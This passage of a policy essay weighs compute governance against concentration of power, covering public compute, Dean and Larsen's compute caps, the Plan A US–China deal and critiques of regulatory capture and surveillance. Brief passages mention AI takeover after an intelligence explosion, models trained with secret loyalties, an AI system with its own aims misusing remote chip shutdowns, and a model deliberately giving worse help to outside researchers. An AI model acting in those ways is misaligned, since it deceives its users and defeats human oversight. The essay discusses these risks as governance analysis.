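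A delay at Moonshot would also affect people outside China. Most of the important open-weight models come from China, so a rule that slows Chinese developers also slows improvement in the models that a company in Brazil or a hobbyist in Ohio can run without an American developer's permission.

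## Could compute controls limit or spread power?

The rules in force in 2026 mostly either require developers to report on large models or restrict chip sales to foreign buyers. They do little for people who have no large-scale compute. A government that wanted to help them could supply compute, limit how the leading companies use theirs, or require several parties to approve the largest projects. In each case, someone would have to enforce the rule against the strongest company or country it covers.

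### Public compute

Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and offers to particular groups, usually researchers. The best-known American scheme is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It combines time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from 26 companies and non-profits, including Microsoft and Nvidia. In August 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves) estimated that the pilot provided 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, about as much as 5,000 H100 chips.

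OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, so NAIRR, a resource for a whole country's researchers, had 0.3 per cent as much compute as one company. The true share may be lower, because NAIRR's total equals only about 3,800 chips at the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second.

The gap has probably grown since. OpenAI has been tripling its spending on compute each year, and if its compute tripled in 2026 too, NAIRR would need 15,000 H100s just to keep its 0.3 per cent. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security was still asking Congress to pay for more public compute. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

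Europe has a larger programme, EuroHPC, which shares supercomputers among European countries and has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers use the machines free of charge, and companies can use them if they publish their results. The European Union also planned to open 15 "AI factories" by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. But Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than EuroHPC has for all seven years.

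California has only begun to plan a public cluster, called CalCompute. SB 53 set up a group to study it but did not specify how big it should be. China treats compute more like a public utility. Its national network connects computing centres that researchers and companies can pay to use, and Chinese cities have opened more than 30 centres of their own. Nagar and Eaves expect American export controls to limit what these centres can offer.

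### What 5,000 chips can do

If NAIRR's 5,000 H100s were in one place and used for nothing else, they could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in a month. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than two years. In practice, many users share them. If the chips were split evenly among 500 projects, each project would have ten and could perform 10^23 operations in about a year, more than it took to train the protein model AlphaFold 2. Ten H100s also have enough memory to run GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, so a university could study how it behaves without asking a developer for access.

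Researchers can use public compute on this scale to test what companies claim about their models, or to work on diseases and languages that no company finds profitable. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center mapped nearly 30 alternatives to concentrated AI and found that they don't depend on matching the frontier. It also found that frontier training and chip manufacturing remain concentrated, and a few thousand public chips won't change that. If every frontier developer cut researchers off, NAIRR could not provide a replacement.

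A rich country could afford a much larger public system. Renting 100,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 39 days, would cost about $2.4 billion a year at October 2026 prices. Smaller countries could share the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The members would have a model that neither the US nor the Chinese government could withdraw. But they would probably have to buy American-designed chips, and the US government could refuse to license the exports.

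The main objection to public compute is that much of the money goes to companies that are already powerful. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body), Davies and Vipra (2025) warn that offering vouchers for commercial clouds, as India does, may simply subsidise the incumbents. A government that owns a supercomputer can at least decide who uses it, but it still has to buy the chips from Nvidia or one of a few rivals. Davies and Vipra therefore want governments to combine public compute with measures against market concentration.

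### Making it easier to leave a supplier

Competition rules can weaken a supplier's hold over its customers without increasing the supply of chips. Gahntz, for example, proposes rules that would make cloud services interoperable and easier to leave.

Customers can also become tied to one kind of chip. Developers need Nvidia's own software, CUDA, to use its chips, so they have to rewrite programs if they change supplier. AI may be making the switch easier. In an investor video that Willison quotes, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains that moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. If ordinary customers could get the same help, leaving Nvidia would become much cheaper without any new law, but so far the benefit has gone to a company that already had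 one of the strongest models.

Governments could enforce rules that let customers switch suppliers, even against the largest cloud companies, because those companies want to keep doing business in their countries. However, the right to switch helps little during a shortage, when no other supplier has chips to spare. It also does not protect a customer if a government orders every supplier to drop them.

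### Limiting research at the leading companies

Public compute and easier switching do not stop the leading companies from pulling further ahead. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of these companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed limiting the share of a company's compute that it may use to make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen both work with the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI.

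A company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and staff would decide whether each job helped make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

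Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The invented company resembles Anthropic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

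The company in the example keeps all its chips, but its customers get more than twice as much of the chips' computing power. This could lower prices and let more people use strong models. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives the spread of power through outside access as one reason not to count all of a company's work towards the limit.

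Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In such a period, AI systems would improve AI faster and faster, with little human help. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

A cap on the share of compute a company can use for a purpose restricts it less as its total compute grows. In the example, a company that went from 66 per cent to 15 per cent would have 4.4 times less compute for improving its models. If its total compute quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's spending has, it would regain the original amount after 13 months. It would still have less than without the cap, but its research would be growing again.

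The cap also wouldn't change who is ahead. If every company obeyed the same percentage, one with ten times as many chips would still have ten times as much compute for research. Smaller developers would gain on the leaders only if the cap exempted them. But a uniform percentage has an advantage when the government might abuse its power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a government can't easily use such a rule to punish one company it dislikes. That would be much easier if officials decided case by case which companies were too dangerous.

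*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, contains several alternatives. One would require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. Another would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until it was at least nine months old, so the public would usually get the model first. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean slightly prefer a compute cap, but would ideally combine it with such a delay.

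### How a company could cheat

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could undermine almost any plan to slow AI by using chips that auditors don't know about. Even a rule that only required safety measures would fail if a company could switch them off on hidden chips. Auditors would therefore have to check how many chips a company has, as well as what it does with them.

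A company could also describe research on capabilities as research on safety, or pay someone else to generate training data so that the work never appeared in its own log. Dean and Larsen accept that a determined company could cheat their basic method, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap could spend 21 per cent on improving capabilities, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

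Even an honest company may find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the same experiment may serve both. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding the question by making companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

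Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also announced that it would let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. This is a useful trial, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Dean and Larsen would start by including the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. That law's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, so they want to move the figures to financial disclosures, or to a law with stronger penalties, as soon as possible. Congress may have to pass such a law. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out in a comment that no existing federal statute explicitly mentions how companies divide their compute.

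### Sharing the best model

AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a limit on the leading AI company that would not restrict its chips. In a June 2026 thread that Willison reproduces, Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Anthropic had just announced nearly the opposite. It would keep using its best model for such research, but Fable 5 would quietly give worse help to outsiders developing frontier models. Anthropic withdrew that policy after researchers protested.

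Howard does not want to slow AI research himself, but he offered the rule as what a leading company should accept if it says it wants to. He also wrote that the frontier would, by definition, not advance under this rule. That doesn't follow, because a competitor could use the leader's model to build a better one, and would then become the leader and fall under the ban. The frontier could keep advancing as the lead changed hands. The rule would therefore do more to stop one company from pulling far ahead than to slow AI down.

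Most people would gain little directly, because frontier research also takes a great many chips. The main beneficiaries would be other large developers.

The essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* develops a milder version. Once a company used a model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at competing companies. The leader could still use the model but would gain no research advantage from having built it, so companies would have less reason to race to automate AI research. However, according to the essay, the rule would probably speed up AI at first by bringing weaker companies back into the race.

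A regulator would have to check that competitors got the full model at a price they could afford. Howard's ban would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to watch how the leader's own researchers worked. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose could help, since they would record which model each internal job used. But the leader might avoid being ranked first by keeping its best model secret.

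### Requiring several parties to agree

Governments could also give others a veto over a leader's largest training runs. Heim and colleagues list guardrails built into hardware as one way to enforce rules through compute. Chip designers might, for example, make chips that could join a very large training run only with digital approval from several parties, such as the developer, its government and an international body.

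Requiring several parties to approve a training run would divide power only if the parties were independent. Five American companies might each hold a key, but the US government could order all of them to approve a run or to block it. If the United States and China each held a key, neither could train a much stronger model without the other's approval, and either could stop everyone else from training one. Requiring only three approvals out of five would stop any one party from vetoing a run, but any three could then agree to shut out the other two.

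Requiring approval for training would also not restrain someone who already had a dangerous model. To do that, the keyholders would need to approve inference as well, which would give them power over ordinary users.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, the most detailed plan for dividing control between rival states. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen, Dean and their four co-authors recommend such a deal but don't predict it. They fear that without one, people will lose control of AI or a tiny group will use it to control everyone else.

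Under Plan A, both countries would know where nearly all AI chips were, 98.5 per cent according to the short news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would have been 240,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 16 days. A secret project could therefore still be large, although the official ones would be far larger.

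Companies would have to publish all their AI research, which would allow dozens of them around the world to catch up with the frontier. Governments would limit how quickly anyone could add chips and robots. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments would auction permits for this capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

Compute would become much more widely distributed. In the scenario, the share of the world's compute held by countries other than the United States and China rises from 12 per cent before the deal to 45 per cent in 2040. The American share falls from 80 per cent to 35, while China's rises from 8 to 20.

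Each side could also destroy the other's compute if the other side cheated. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how it might work. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

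Critics have objected that this arrangement amounts to mass surveillance. Another question is whether anyone could check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras at once if governments let them in.

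Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for verifying this were still not ready in December 2026. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres until the tools were ready.

### Would a country carry out the threat?

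Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centres to punish cheating. A country that did so would lose its own data centres in return, along with factories and robots, which might make up most of its economy by the 2030s. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear first strike could also stop it from enforcing Plan A.

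The threat would also be weaker against the United States. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States would have less than twice as much compute as China in 2040 if nobody destroyed anything, but ten times as much if both sides lost their data centres. So China would have a strong reason not to carry out the threat, even if it caught the United States cheating.

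Forethought's other main worry is that the deal could collapse after several years. Plan A holds back software while letting the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. The first country to start might gain a lead that nobody could challenge, and China would be in a better position to win than it is now.

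Forethought would therefore begin by banning new chip factories and data centres, and let software improve slowly. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter who had worked on the project also preferred heavy limits on chip supply, and thought these limits could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

A freeze on chips may be safer than Plan A, but it would do less to spread power. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and a freeze would tend to preserve its lead. Plan A lets other countries catch up by adding chips, so no country has to give any up.

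Public research creates a similar conflict. Another commenter feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware that no inspector would find, and wanted to make sharing such discoveries a crime. But a different commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of the method, each could use it in a secret project.

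### Who could restrain a government?

Governments are strong enough to enforce most of these rules on companies. In June 2026 the United States took Anthropic's best models off the market in one evening, so it could surely make a company open its logs or obey a cap. Restraining the government itself is much harder. Dean and Larsen count all outside users as customers, whether hospitals or armies, so a company could obey a cap on research while selling most of the extra computing power to the Pentagon.

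The government might also take over the companies. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) argued that American politicians who believed in superintelligence would not leave it in private hands, and that they already had the legal powers to seize it. The same government would then own the chips, appoint the auditors and hold the American key to any shared system.

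Courts and legislatures could resist from within. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips, but both would be taking a great risk. China could enforce Plan A on the United States only because the United States had agreed to put its data centres within China's reach. To agree to this, an American president would have to fear superintelligence more than losing the country's lead. For a deal signed in 2029 to last, the presidents elected in 2032 and 2036 would have to feel the same.

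## Could compute controls themselves concentrate power?

A regulator that can stop the largest companies from training a model has power over all of them. Critics of compute controls fear that those companies would capture the regulator, or that a government would use the controls to stay in office. These objections apply to some kinds of control much more than to others.

### Who would keep the strongest models?

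In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued against licences for developing frontier models. He was responding to a white paper that called for safety standards and perhaps licences. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Three years later, Howard proposed that the leading AI company stop using its best model for research.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on that guarantee therefore can't let the public have the model itself. People would get a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while the developer's staff kept the full version. The staff could retrain it for any purpose, study how it works inside, and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders could.

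If AI is only moderately powerful, this hardly matters, and ordinary liability can deal with misuse. But the white paper's rules were meant for AI that becomes the most powerful technology in history. Nobody could compete without the full model, so everyone who cared about money or power would try to get it. Some would bribe or blackmail employees for a copy of the weights. Large companies and governments would pay to train their own. Ambitious people would seek senior jobs at the developers or on the licensing board, which Howard thought might become the most powerful group in the world. The rules would leave the strongest AI with people who stole it and people who were best at rising through large organisations.

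Howard would regulate how people use models but leave development unregulated. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable for it, and companies would have to disclose plans to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Defenders would have the same models as attackers, because the best ones would be open.

The gap Howard feared has opened without licences. The European, Californian and New York laws on frontier AI don't require permission to train a model, yet Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners it chose. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. The cost of training and the companies' own caution have been enough to keep those models from the public. Licensing could still widen the gap if it stopped open-weight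 developers, who do the most to limit it. Howard's argument is therefore strongest against rules that would stop those developers, and much weaker against a duty to report a training run.

Some of Howard's premises look weaker now. He thought governments could never enforce limits on training compute because volunteers could pool their gaming cards over the internet, but training runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier ones. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. But on 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits on their own industry. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount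 of computing.

Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This fits poorly with his prediction that criminals would steal models from their developers. If theft is that likely, a government has good reason to care how a company protects a model before releasing it.

### Could a strict regime become permanent?

A technical expert who played a leading part in advising the US government on chip export controls has made a more general argument on the forum LessWrong about some proposals to slow AI by controlling the whole world's supply of compute. Whoever ran such a regime would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and so much would depend on compute. Political leaders would be more likely to abuse the regime to make their own rule permanent during a period of democratic decline. The expert thinks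 the result could be worse than having no future, since it might include vast suffering.

Such a regime would also be hard to keep narrow. The expert spent months looking for a way to block dangerous uses of AI chips without affecting other users, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. A commenter on the post thought that a ban on AI would need a world government able to suppress any opposition, since nuclear controls had failed to stop North Korea. The expert agreed that this was at least a risk.

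The expert who makes this argument considers some export controls and identity checks on customers justifiable, and asks only that people who want stricter measures count the danger of tyranny among the drawbacks. Supporters of controls therefore can't answer the argument by pointing out that the present rules are mild.

Supporters of compute controls can answer that a world without them may also end in tyranny. Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. Alexander expects one company to win the race to superintelligence if nobody slows it. The company's government might then merge with it or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. None of these outcomes would leave ordinary people much say. Alexander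 thinks that anyone who rejects Plan A should explain what else would prevent them.

Whether a strict compute regime is a smaller danger than a dominant AI company depends partly on which one's power is easier to undo. A company's lead has often lasted less than a year because rivals bought chips and caught up. A regime that controlled every new chip could prevent rivals from doing this. But if the leading company's AI became able to improve itself very quickly, the company's lead might never end either.

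Governments can also abuse their power over AI without a compute law. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 without a chip registry or a remote off switch. LawAI, which studies AI and the law, considers it a serious problem when the government uses powers not designed for frontier AI and gives the company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this soon. A good statute could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

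But the June order worked because Anthropic obeys American law and its models run in data centres that it can switch off. The same order would not have stopped people from running an open-weight model they had already downloaded, or a foreign developer from training a new one. A strict global regime would aim to prevent both, which is why it would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the powers governments already have.

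### Rules that the leading company asks for

Companies may also use regulation to weaken their competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made this charge against a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws that would slow development down. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, gives most of the details. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the time they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or government-licensed outside testers would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do, with much the same access as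 employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen, before using a new model to help build the next one. An agency could block a release, or even a training run, if a model became too capable for its safeguards.

Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, which Howard had warned against. In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers limits based on what a model can do. But judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough gives officials more room to favour or punish particular companies than a uniform compute limit would. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

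Sacks argues that only very large companies could afford these requirements. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He thinks the rules would not work at all for the many small, specialised models that businesses now build for themselves.

He is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. Suppose that testing, audits and extra staff cost $20 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of a $1 billion annual AI budget, but about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $20 million figure is invented, and the real cost would depend on how many tests the law required and who paid for them.

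Small companies might not pay anything, depending on how the law defined a frontier developer. Quartz (2026) reports that a framework Anthropic published in June would have covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up that rented enough chips to train one such model would be exempt. If Congress kept both conditions, Sacks's objection would apply to medium-sized AI companies but hardly to small ones.

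Without the financial condition, Sacks would have a much better case. In October, he wrote about a draft bill by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Kumar and Manning's forecast of rapid growth in the number of models above that level gives his prediction some support. A law that counts the original training run, as California's does, might cover a small business that adapts a very large open-weight model, even though someone else paid for nearly all the compute.

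Unlike a fixed cost, the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, since that company would lose the most help with its research. Its competitors could use the time to catch up, so an incumbent that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for this. Parekh reports that Anthropic is already applying a 14-day version to itself.

A company can also benefit from rules that are too weak. Safety advocates attacked the October draft because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware). A company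 that wanted to avoid restrictions would then need to win over only one agency, and a president who controlled that agency could protect a favoured company.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft. By November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies should still be liable for harm even if they complied. Both provisions would make it harder for a captured federal agency to protect a company.

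In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei acknowledges part of this difficulty. He thinks Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' behaviour when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. Who writes the details of the rules matters more than whether he is sincere. If Congress copied Anthropic's existing practices into law, Anthropic would have to change little, while its competitors might have to change a great deal.

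Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's strict liability rules were due to start on 9 December. Product liability avoids giving an agency the power to decide who may build AI, but courts act after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster. It could also be hard on open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model or supervise its users. Howard, who wants more open models, would hold the person who misuses a model liable, and usually not its maker.

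Exempting small companies also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and change. A law that exempted every small developer to avoid regulatory capture would exempt those models too.

### Would Plan A create a surveillance state?

Several critics called Plan A's tracking of AI chips an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They feared that governments would have to monitor computing in general, and that enforcing the rules would give officials an excuse to intrude further.

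Alexander replied in July 2026 that the plan mostly involves inspections and paperwork for a small number of companies. Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would have to register with the government and let inspectors in. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that trained models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and show that they were running the code they claimed to run.

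Alexander compares compute controls with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register, submit to inspections and guard their stocks. The drug rules cause shortages and annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and nobody thinks the rules have made the country a dictatorship. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. Alexander guesses that if American industries were ranked by how annoying regulation makes them to work in, compute controls would move the chip industry from about the middle to the 95th percentile.

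Phones and laptops would stay outside the system. Alexander cites an estimate that someone would have to link between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. But at current growth rates, production of consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. If it were on course to double, Plan A might limit production with tradable permits, require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. Buyers would pay more but would not need a licence.

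Alexander also argues that much of what critics fear already exists. In January 2026, the Trump administration made some chip exporters check their customers' identities, their customers' customers and the physical security of the sites, and Alexander knew of no critic of Plan A who had objected. About a dozen OpenAI employees once debated whether to warn the authorities about a user who had described gun violence. The company decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would ban consumer AI services from keeping user data, so people would have more privacy in this respect than they do now.

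This reply to the charge of mass surveillance is convincing, but the comparison with medicines is less reassuring than Alexander suggests. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can read. AI rules that extended to customers in the same way would record who used AI, and Plan A's opponents would be right. The plan avoids this because its rules stop at the data centre.

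The comparison also leaves out Plan A's most powerful tool. Chips would eventually contain software that lets either the American or the Chinese government shut them down at any time, whereas health officials cannot remotely deactivate the pills in a pharmacy. Either government would have power over people even without reading their conversations, because it could turn off the machines that most people's AI runs on.

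Alexander treats the concentration of power as a real risk and relies on Plan A's sharing of research and compute to limit it. The plan's designers expect that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. But Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search people's computers for old ones. A company with enough chips could use the published research to build its own model, but someone with one gaming card could not, so individuals would lose independence to companies and states.

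Alexander calls the open-weight ban a real loss of freedom, and admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the requirement to publish research. That possibility seems to be the best objection to Plan A. A government could easily keep restrictions on models once it had them, while sharing research and compute would mean giving up an advantage year after year.

### One project or several?

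Some people would go further and merge the leading Western developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the five leading American developers had pooled their compute at the end of 2025, they would have had about three and a half times as much as OpenAI, which used the most of the five.

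Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, think that combining AI development into a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell good models widely, because customers can go elsewhere. A single project would not face these pressures. It would also probably become more closely tied to the government than several projects could, because there is only one president. Someone who wanted to train a secret loyalty into its models would have fewer independent experts to fool.

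A well-designed project could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a monopoly that shares its models because of a policy is less dependable than a company that would go bankrupt if it didn't share them. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring its own checks once it became hugely powerful.

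The opposing view is that some monopoly is necessary because dangerous capabilities would otherwise spread. If AI could design weapons against which there was no good defence, one careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23 per cent a year. A single project would face only the 5 per cent risk, and it could probably afford better security.

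Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project might be harder to steal from, but expect more people to try. In the example, merging the projects would improve security unless the risk of theft from the remaining project rose to more than four and a half times what it was. They think a merger would be more useful against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive. The government could also require several projects to meet high security standards, which would keep some of the security benefit without creating a monopoly.

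The effect on the race with China is just as uncertain. A merger would end most of the competition between Western companies and might give the United States a large enough lead to slow down when the risks were greatest. It might also prompt China to merge its own developers and speed up. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and acknowledge that someone more worried about it could reasonably choose a single project.

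Even if the project prevented theft, the capability would spread as algorithms improved and developers with much less compute reached the same level independently. To keep its monopoly, the project or its government would have to stop everyone else, including developers abroad, from training such models. The case for a monopoly therefore depends on the kind of worldwide regime that the LessWrong post warns about.

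### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can help powerful people and institutions keep their power and can entrench authoritarian governments. They propose five guardrails against this.

| Guardrail | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | Controls cover industrial AI chips and very large training runs, and leave consumer devices alone |
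| Protect privacy | Regulators collect only what they need, perhaps only a signal that a training run followed the rules |
| Use controls only where prior checks are justified | Compute rules apply to harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards |
| Review the controls often | Regulators reconsider thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year |
| Add legal safeguards | Laws limit what regulators may demand and from whom, and provide for public comment, court review, whistle-blower protection and public reports |

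Excluding consumer devices and limiting what regulators can see would answer most of the surveillance objection. But Sastry and colleagues admit that someone might one day train dangerous models on many linked gaming cards. They say governments may then have to rely more on tools other than compute controls, whereas Plan A would extend its controls to consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues' approach accepts that some AI will escape control, so it gives governments less reason to keep expanding the controls.

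The guardrails offer some protection against capture. A high threshold spares small companies, and regular reviews let a regulator raise it as training gets cheaper. Public comment may help less, since large companies can pay people to answer every consultation. Each review also gives these companies another chance to weaken the rules.

None of the guardrails would narrow the gap Howard describes between people with full access to the strongest models and everyone else. They limit what a regulator can do, so a developer could still keep its best model for its own staff. They also leave open whether there should be a single AGI project, though Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised development could waste much of AI's economic potential unless many people could build on the results.

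Court review and limits written into law would be the main protection against a permanent regime, but they work only while the government obeys its courts and legislature. They can also be slow, and a court case over the June 2026 order might well have outlasted the order.

The choice of controls may therefore matter more than the safeguards around them. A chip registry would show a future autocrat where the data centres were, but the autocrat would still need police or soldiers willing to seize them. An off switch in every chip would remove that need. Sastry and colleagues think that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, partly because hackers, or an AI system with aims of its own, could also use the switch.

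## What can still be governed if capable models run at home?

Models that fit on a home computer are about nine months behind the frontier, so much of what only a data centre can do today may run on a gaming computer within a year or so. A government that exempts personal hardware from compute controls, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, would then lose control over those capabilities. To keep control, it would have to regulate what people do with their home computers.

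Training a frontier model at home is much further off than running one. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 H100s 39 days. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, it will be about six and a half years before a single H100 could get the same result in the same time. Until then, a government that watches data centres can still influence who makes new models. But it can't stop people from running models they have already downloaded unless it looks inside their computers.

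### Restricting home hardware

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would not restrict home computers unless their production were on course to double. Governments might then require permits, or chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI. Scott Alexander, who defends Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, compares the permits to a temporary tax. Buyers would pay more until the redesigned chips were ready, which manufacturers could then sell in any quantity.

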